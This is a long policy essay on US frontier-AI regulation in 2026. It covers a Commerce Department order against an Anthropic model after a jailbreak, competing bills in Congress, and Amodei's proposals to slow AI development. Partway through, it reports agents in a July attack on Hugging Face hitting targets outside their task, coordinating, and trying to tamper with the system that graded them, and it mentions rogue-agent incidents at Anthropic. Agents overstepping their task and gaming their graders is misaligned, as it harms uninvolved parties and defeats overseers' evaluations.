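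The order lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to help with the tests, and computing power for research.

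Nearly everything known about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in calling it minor. Two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made this point in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), noting that the order threatened the company's reputation for safety shortly before a possible stock market listing, and that Anthropic responded mainly by arguing that other models had the same weakness. They describe its motive fairly, but its argument could still be correct. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested its old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The government also had Amazon's report, so officials could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with weaker models.

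The government also has a reasonable defence. Officials had learned of a hole in the safeguards of a model that had been public for three days, and Anthropic said the unprotected version was better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. A short halt to check the report was a sensible precaution. But the check Anthropic describes, giving the same task to older models, should take days at most, and the controls on Fable lasted two and a half weeks.

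The choice of law also made the remedy a poor fit. The order restricted only foreigners, but American criminals can use a jailbreak just as easily. It protected against Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

Amodei had written on 10 June that government should be able to block or reverse dangerous releases. When the government did so on 12 June, Anthropic replied that it wanted this power to operate through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The reply is consistent with its policy framework, published two days earlier. Under that framework, the government could not have acted on the Amazon report alone. It would first have needed either a finding of significant risk from an outside evaluator or Anthropic itself, or a breach of a procedural duty, and then a court's approval.

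### Fast decisions without published standards

Neither Commerce nor the industry had an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work an attacker needs to turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. Ideally, a company would not write the scale that decides when its own product is withdrawn, but any published scale would have let the two sides debate the jailbreak's severity instead of each other's motives.

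The administration's motives were in question because the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security reported speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic. Bove, citing Politico, adds that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether Commerce would have treated another company the same way.

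OpenAI limited public access to its new model GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner. In August ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The claim that the criteria are unspecified is easy to support, but "regularly" is harder to check because companies may agree to delays in private. The senators named only the Anthropic and OpenAI cases.

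Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four Democratic colleagues sent their letter to the administration on 4 August. They asked what standards and legal authorities it was using, which officials made the decisions, and how a company could appeal. They did not oppose intervention, and cited the July attack on Hugging Face as a reason the government could not be passive. They worried that customers who might lose an American model overnight would switch to Chinese ones. As evidence, they noted that one Chinese AI developer's share price had roughly doubled after the 12 June order. Share prices move for many reasons, but a business that lost Fable without warning had reason to keep an alternative model available.

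The administration's policy had also become hard to interpret. On 2 June Trump specified in his order that its voluntary scheme did not authorise compulsory licensing, and ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement. The two actions were legally compatible, because the disclaimer covered only the section of the order on the voluntary scheme and Commerce acted under a different law. But a company planning a release could not have guessed from the order that Commerce would require a licence.

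In June, an official used an old statute to stop a frontier model three days after its release, which is strong evidence against any claim that the US government as a whole can't keep up with AI. But the statute didn't cover AI safety, so the official had to decide what counted as too dangerous as he went along. An executive order can't fully solve this problem, since the next president, or the same one, can revoke it. Congress can write a standard that binds the government as well as the companies, give developers a right of appeal, and fund staff. Amodei's argument about speed is about how long Congress takes to do those things.

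### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, six days before Amodei's essay, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, inviting comments before they introduced a bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) quotes Obernolte as calling the draft a step towards clear federal rules that promote innovation and protect against emerging risks.

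The draft would write existing federal AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). An AI safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

The sponsors' next proposal addressed those dangers much more strongly. On 23 July, with two more members from each party, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That was 107 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of task AI models can complete doubles in about that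 time.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts heavier duties on larger developers. A developer counts as large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has. Unlike SB 53, the bill has the government set minimum requirements for the framework. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to write them and would review them every year.

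The bill would also require developers to report a loss of control of a frontier model, or the theft of its weights, within 72 hours, whether or not anybody was hurt. This would close the gap that left the Hugging Face attack outside California's law.

Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company had kept its promises and whether its precautions were adequate. It would report at least every six months and cover models the company used only internally. The developer would have to answer each recommendation, and the verifier would then say whether the answer was good enough. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, though the department's regulations might.

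A developer's precautions are "adequate" here if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Under this test, a verifier could approve a model with a significant chance of causing a catastrophe if it was also expected to produce cures for major diseases. Verifiers would have to value benefits that nobody has yet seen, and developers would have a strong incentive to overstate them.

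The power to stop a model belongs to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would work as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the department must hold and decide within 30 days. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
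3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then the secretary may replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on fresh findings.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

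The bill defines "imminent" broadly, to include a catastrophic risk that is already present. A public model would probably qualify before anyone had tried to misuse it if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen and testers had bypassed its filters. Of all the bills, this one comes closest to the power Amodei described in his essay. But it does not require anyone to test a model before release, so the secretary would have to learn of the danger in time.

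The bill would have improved on the June episode in some ways. The secretary would have to describe the danger, set conditions for lifting the order, notify Congress within three days and publish any final order. No official, including the president, could use another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce could still try to use export law by citing a lesser security concern, and a narrow jailbreak might qualify. Apart from constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, so an order as long as the one against Fable could end before a judge saw the evidence.

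One provision looks especially weak if AI is improving exponentially. It lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, developers will need less computing power to build an equally dangerous model, and some of those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

The other problem is the timing of preemption. States could no longer enforce "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" leaves it unclear whether existing laws such as SB 53 would survive. If they did not, states would have to stop enforcing them the day the bill became law, a year before developers' main federal duties began. States could still enforce general laws, so California's nuisance suit against OpenAI could probably continue. State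 attorneys general could also sue under the federal act once it applied.

### The Secure AI Act

Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, S. 5061, on 21 July (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would make Trump's voluntary review compulsory. The law firm King & Spalding explains in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that developers would have to give the NSA a working copy of a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release.

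The bill covers any model that performs well, or could do so after modification, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public health. It has no computing threshold. A board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop and update the tests used to decide which models are covered. This approach suits a fast-moving technology better than the fixed thresholds in the FRONTIER Act, but a company may not know whether the law covers its model until somebody has tested it.

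Under Warner's bill, the NSA could advise a developer but could not block a release. If the NSA found on the twentieth day that a model could take down a power grid, the developer could still release it on the twenty-second. A company that denied the NSA access would be fined at least $100,000 a day. At that minimum, a year of fines would total $36.5 million, less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its August rate. Although the bill makes access mandatory, it is closer to a transparency rule than to binding regulation, with disclosure to the NSA rather than to the public.

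Neither bill got far in 2026. The House bill went to committee on the day it was introduced and was still pending there in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 16 September, Trahan and her fellow Democrat Don Beyer led members of both parties in calling on House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). In July, King & Spalding had judged Warner's bills unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended.

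Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Within four months of Mythos Preview, members of both parties had proposed a power to stop dangerous models, which is faster than Amodei's image of Treebeard would suggest. The delay came afterwards, when House leaders had to find time for a vote.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

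Meanwhile, Anthropic was circulating its own bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The table compares the main provisions of Anthropic's bill with the company's June proposals and the FRONTIER Act.

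| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's leaked bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must be qualified and have no financial stake; government might rate them | Need no licence | Need a licence from the Commerce Department |
| Grounds for stopping a model | A finding of significant risk, or a breach of reporting or evaluation duties | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk, including one already present |
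| Who decides | An agency or a court, depending on the option Congress chooses | A court, before any block | The commerce secretary, with court review of final orders |
| State laws | Congress overrides them only if it adopts the strongest measures | Overrides some of them | Overrides new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |

Anthropic had not changed its position on evaluators much. The June framework did not require evaluators to be licensed either, although licensing is one obvious safeguard against the lenient evaluators Anthropic warned about in it.

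The retreat on blocking models is much larger. In June an evaluator's finding of significant risk could have been enough to restrict a model. Under the leaked bill the government would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, which is difficult when the danger is that an unknown person may misuse a model at an unknown time. By then Anthropic had been subject to an order issued without a court, published evidence or an appeal, so it had an understandable reason to want a judge involved first. But a law can also protect developers by letting an emergency order take effect immediately and requiring quick judicial review afterward, as ARI's plan does.

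The leaked bill also fails the test for preemption that Anthropic set in June, because it gives no agency the power to block releases and is therefore weaker than the framework's toughest options. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording, which addresses the complaint about preemption but not the one about the missing power to block releases.

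Companies often draft bills they think can pass rather than the ones they would prefer, and Anthropic may have done so here. In 2024 it could plausibly say that nothing stronger than transparency rules was politically possible. That defence was weaker by October 2026, because three Republicans and three Democrats had sponsored a bill that gave the government more power over releases. An essay asking for binding rules shows little commitment if the company's lobbyists then ask for less. Anthropic's draft bill is therefore better evidence than the essay of how seriously the company means Amodei's argument, and the promised revision will be better evidence than either.

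### After the midterms

Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. Supporters of any bill still pending in January will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. The Democrats' 2026 proposals are the best guide to what they will attempt. Warner and his four colleagues want a law that sets public standards for restricting models, and Trahan already has Republican partners for the FRONTIER Act. King & Spalding suggests that compulsory access to frontier models and rules for data centres may carry over into 2027.

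AI safety and data centres may compete for attention in Congress. Warner introduced a separate bill in July that would make large data centres disclose their water and electricity use, and Reuters reported after the election that investors feared the Democratic victory would slow data centre construction. Voters can see data centres and their electricity bills but not safety evaluations, so a Congress that responds to public anger about AI could spend its first year on electricity.

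Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. His objections in May and June suggest that he would resist a general licensing system or a long compulsory review. He might find the FRONTIER Act easier to accept, because it would let his commerce secretary suspend models and would override many state rules, as the White House has wanted since at least March. But the act would also explicitly limit the president's freedom to act under other laws. Some Democrats, meanwhile, will not want to give up state laws while he controls the federal regulator.

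The executive may also prefer to avoid legislation. Leading AI companies have proposed an industry body to oversee safety standards, modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. King & Spalding cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the companies. Such a body could start work sooner than a new agency, but the companies would be supervising themselves unless Congress gave someone else authority over the body.

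Even if signed, the FRONTIER Act would take effect in stages. If Congress reintroduced it in January 2027 and passed it in eleven months, as it did the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders from about December 2027. Large developers would not need their first safety framework or audit until December 2028. If Commerce took its full 180 days to write the licensing rules and then licensed a verifier at once, the largest developers would not have to hire one until mid-2029. Amodei expects powerful AI by mid-2028. At that point the government could stop a model, but no one would yet be required to provide the information it would need to decide which models to stop.

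## September to December 2026: from faster policy to slower AI

Amodei had asked lawmakers to move faster in June, and on 12 September he asked AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Under this approach, which he called pacing, companies would keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

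He had moved towards this position over the summer. In late July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement on pacing addressed to the US government, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The signatories wanted the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but Amodei was asking for that six weeks later.

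### Two reasons to slow down

Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. He wrote that, left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. In April Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos Preview fell short of the company's threshold for automated research. By November the company said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Also after the September essay, METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, which supports Amodei's claim that progress had sped up.

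The second reason was the July attack on Hugging Face. Amodei was struck that OpenAI's agents had acted as a devoted group, some sacrificing themselves so the others could succeed. They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to tamper with the system that graded them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

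He offers that period as a worry rather than a calculation, and it depends on neither the models' alignment nor the world's defences improving much in the meantime. The incident is still better evidence for his new position than Mythos Preview was for the old one. Mythos showed what a model could do if misused, whereas the July agents did harm that nobody had asked for, and did it during testing, when a rule about releases would not have applied.

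Amodei also did not treat the attack as OpenAI's problem alone. Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one involving Mythos 5, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

### "What would you do with the extra time?"

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the largest AI models. Amodei writes that the idea "made little sense back then", because nobody had a good use for the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He says that studying them to learn how a dangerous AI might behave was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can observe the problem and test remedies. He thinks spending an extra year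 or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

This is a good argument about alignment research, but a slowdown in 2023 would have allowed time for other work too. Amodei asked the Senate that July for money to develop better tests. Developing tests, training examiners and passing legislation all take years, and all three can start before a deceptive model exists. A slowdown would also have given the public time to deliberate, which Amodei now lists among the benefits of pacing.

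### Does this revise the June argument?

Either faster legislation or slower AI would narrow the gap described in the June essay. Halving the pace of AI would limit its progress while a bill is pending as much as halving the time Congress takes to pass the bill. At METR's latest rate, the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows about 100-fold while a bill is pending for 24 months. If Congress passes the bill in 12 months, the growth is about 10-fold. It is also about 10-fold if Congress takes the full 24 months but developers slow down until each doubling takes 7.2 months.

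The September essay follows from the premise of the June one, and Amodei's new forecast made the argument more urgent. He expected that a catastrophic swarm might be possible by September 2027, and no bill then before Congress was likely to be in effect by that date.

Amodei did change his mind about what the danger called for. In June he wanted rules for releasing models and left harsher measures for a later stage that he declined to plan for. By September he was proposing limits on development itself, though no law had yet put the June rules into effect. Anyone who had prepared only the June policy would have had an outdated plan by the autumn, which is the strongest evidence that he should have described the next stage in June.

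Slow government is also an obstacle to slowing AI, because one company can slow only its own development and most of what Amodei proposed in September depends on governments.

### Three steps and an accord

Amodei divided the plan into three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models, as well as the finished models.
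2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Without embedded evaluators, no company could tell whether its competitors were keeping a promise to slow down, though the evaluators do not themselves slow anything down. The second step may break antitrust law because it involves competitors agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

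Rivals reacted warmly. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was considering slowing development, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter post *AI* that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed within hours, that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, and that Washington then "called it a hoax".

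Yet by the end of September President Trump and six AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that the signatories promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But it did little for the second step, because audits and board oversight concern how carefully companies check their models rather than how fast they build them.

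### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The table compares these principles with the framework Anthropic had published in June.

| Principle | Anthropic's June framework | Amodei's November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report every six months | An assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally |
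| Testing and blocking | Evaluators need no licence, and the stronger options let government stop releases | Government agencies or licensed organisations do the testing, and government can block releases, training and internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | An evaluator reads the full risk report, uses the models and questions staff | Evaluators have "roughly employee-like access" and check that safety controls work as described |
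| Limit on self-improvement | None | A new model must wait before it helps to improve future models |
| Industry-wide pace | None | Companies may not train or deploy models past set levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match |

The power over training and internal use is the largest change to the first three principles. It would have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face. It also goes much further than the bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, under which the government would have needed a court to find that a catastrophe was imminent. The test is now whether a model presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", and a defined administrative process is meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

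That wording still requires somebody to decide which risks are acceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that government can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He supports the power anyway, because the alternative is to let companies weigh the risks of their own products. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and wants a much greater slowdown than Amodei does.

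**The speed limit.** Amodei suggests that a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities should not help improve later models for its first 60 to 90 days, and that a qualified agency could extend this wait substantially. The limit is meant to draw a line on a spectrum of self-improvement. Companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the far end of the spectrum, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it.

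A waiting period is easier to enforce than a ban on particular kinds of research, because an inspector only needs to know when training finished and what the model has worked on since. But a company could avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. To prevent this, the agency would have to add up the small gains.

Lifland's group estimated the rule's effect under the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. In the group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These medians, which come with very wide uncertainty, fall well short of the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research.

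For the fifth principle, on the industry-wide pace, regulators would need an agreed measure of capability. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal on 4 December but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns to solve problems and write code, so a limit on loss alone would not capture what the model gains in that stage.

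Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap is crude, but officials can measure computing power. Amodei's version requires them to judge whether safety has kept up with capability, and nobody has a good measure of safety. But his version gives companies a reason to do the safety work, because doing it earns them permission to continue.

Amodei also took a firmer line on state laws and liability than Anthropic's leaked bill had. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a company that obeys the new law should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take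 reasonable care.

### What Anthropic did itself

Anthropic took several steps without waiting for a law:

- It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety and security can go ahead.
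- It paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

METR had also begun its outside assessment of Anthropic in October. The company was therefore taking some action on most of the five principles, which weakens the suspicion that Amodei wants rules only for his competitors.

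"A six-week delay is very substantial," Amodei wrote, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group calculated that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks while research continues there and elsewhere, so that AI as a whole hardly slows down.

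The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the difference as a sign of investor pressure. Lifland estimates that applying the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks, more than the postponed training run would.

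The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would take AI past the point where Anthropic could stop it. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days. He argued that a company that might be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do.

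Amodei's case for a law explains why Anthropic would not adopt the full 90-day wait alone. If only Anthropic waited 90 days after every model, companies that did not wait could take its lead within one or two models. This does not explain why 14 days was the right number, and Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment that may grow longer.

### How much did Amodei concede to his critics?

Some critics had called for restrictions on development as soon as the June essay appeared. Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superhuman AI, argued that rules for deployment would not prevent a catastrophe and that governments needed to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide. He also thought a coalition of democracies would leave everyone racing and might tempt the losing side to attack first. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,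 complained that Amodei had played down the risk of losing control of AI by giving it a single throwaway line.

Soares was right about the emphasis, although Amodei had included loss of control among the four risks that developers must test for. By September, loss of control was central to his case. In November he accepted Amadori's main point, but only for the United States, by asking for a power to block training and internal use. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He writes that if Anthropic no longer believed AI could be built safely, it would stop.

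The Toda Peace Institute had made a related objection in June. It argued that risks on the scale Amodei described called for a body broader than any coalition of democracies, and it suggested a United Nations process on verification that would draw on experience with arms control. Amodei's third step partly meets this objection. He wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, but he leaves out most of the countries that a catastrophe would affect.

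### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei means what he says but notes that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow and had not postponed going public. Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise whatever gets in its way. He accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself.

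That accusation is too broad. Amodei had asked for a regulator in June and for compulsory evaluators in September. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company's defection could put the public at risk (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators on ordinary salaries would be tempted to apply for one, while matching salaries would probably have to come from the industry. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that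 approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. A law requiring access would stop Anthropic from sending the evaluators away, but only public money, or a levy on developers that a regulator collects and spends, would deal with the problem of who pays them.

In his November essay, Amodei defends Anthropic's decision to take part in the AI race. He says other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, partly because recruits tell the employers they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate and because a company could set an example from second place.

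Anthropic's own record is another good reason for a law that takes the decision about pace away from the company. In February 2026 it dropped its promises to pause under certain conditions whatever its competitors did. Outsiders could have judged the company against those promises, but it can end a delay that it calls an experiment whenever it likes without breaking its word. Anthropic was more cautious in November than in February, but it had kept the decision to itself, and by then it also had shareholders who could lose money from a longer delay.

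In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That description fits the Republican leadership better than the AI world, where rivals had endorsed pacing in September. Mowshowitz and Lifland supported much of the November outline and complained mainly that it was too weak. Stanton quotes a professor of public affairs who expects Trump to veto any AI regulation, and another expert who thinks Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on safety.

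### China and the length of the American lead

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. Amodei answers that the United States can regulate its own companies and hold China back at the same time. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and protect model weights and research secrets from theft. He would also crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has argued that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

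Slowing frontier AI development in the US might also slow it in China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This helps only to the extent that China relies on American progress, and it would rely on it less as its own research improved.

Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment, but he puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Parekh. The United States could therefore give up its whole lead and still not gain the time he wants, unless export controls lengthened the lead or China slowed down too. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the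 United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei rejects the pause, so his plan depends more heavily on Congress and the White House tightening export controls in time.
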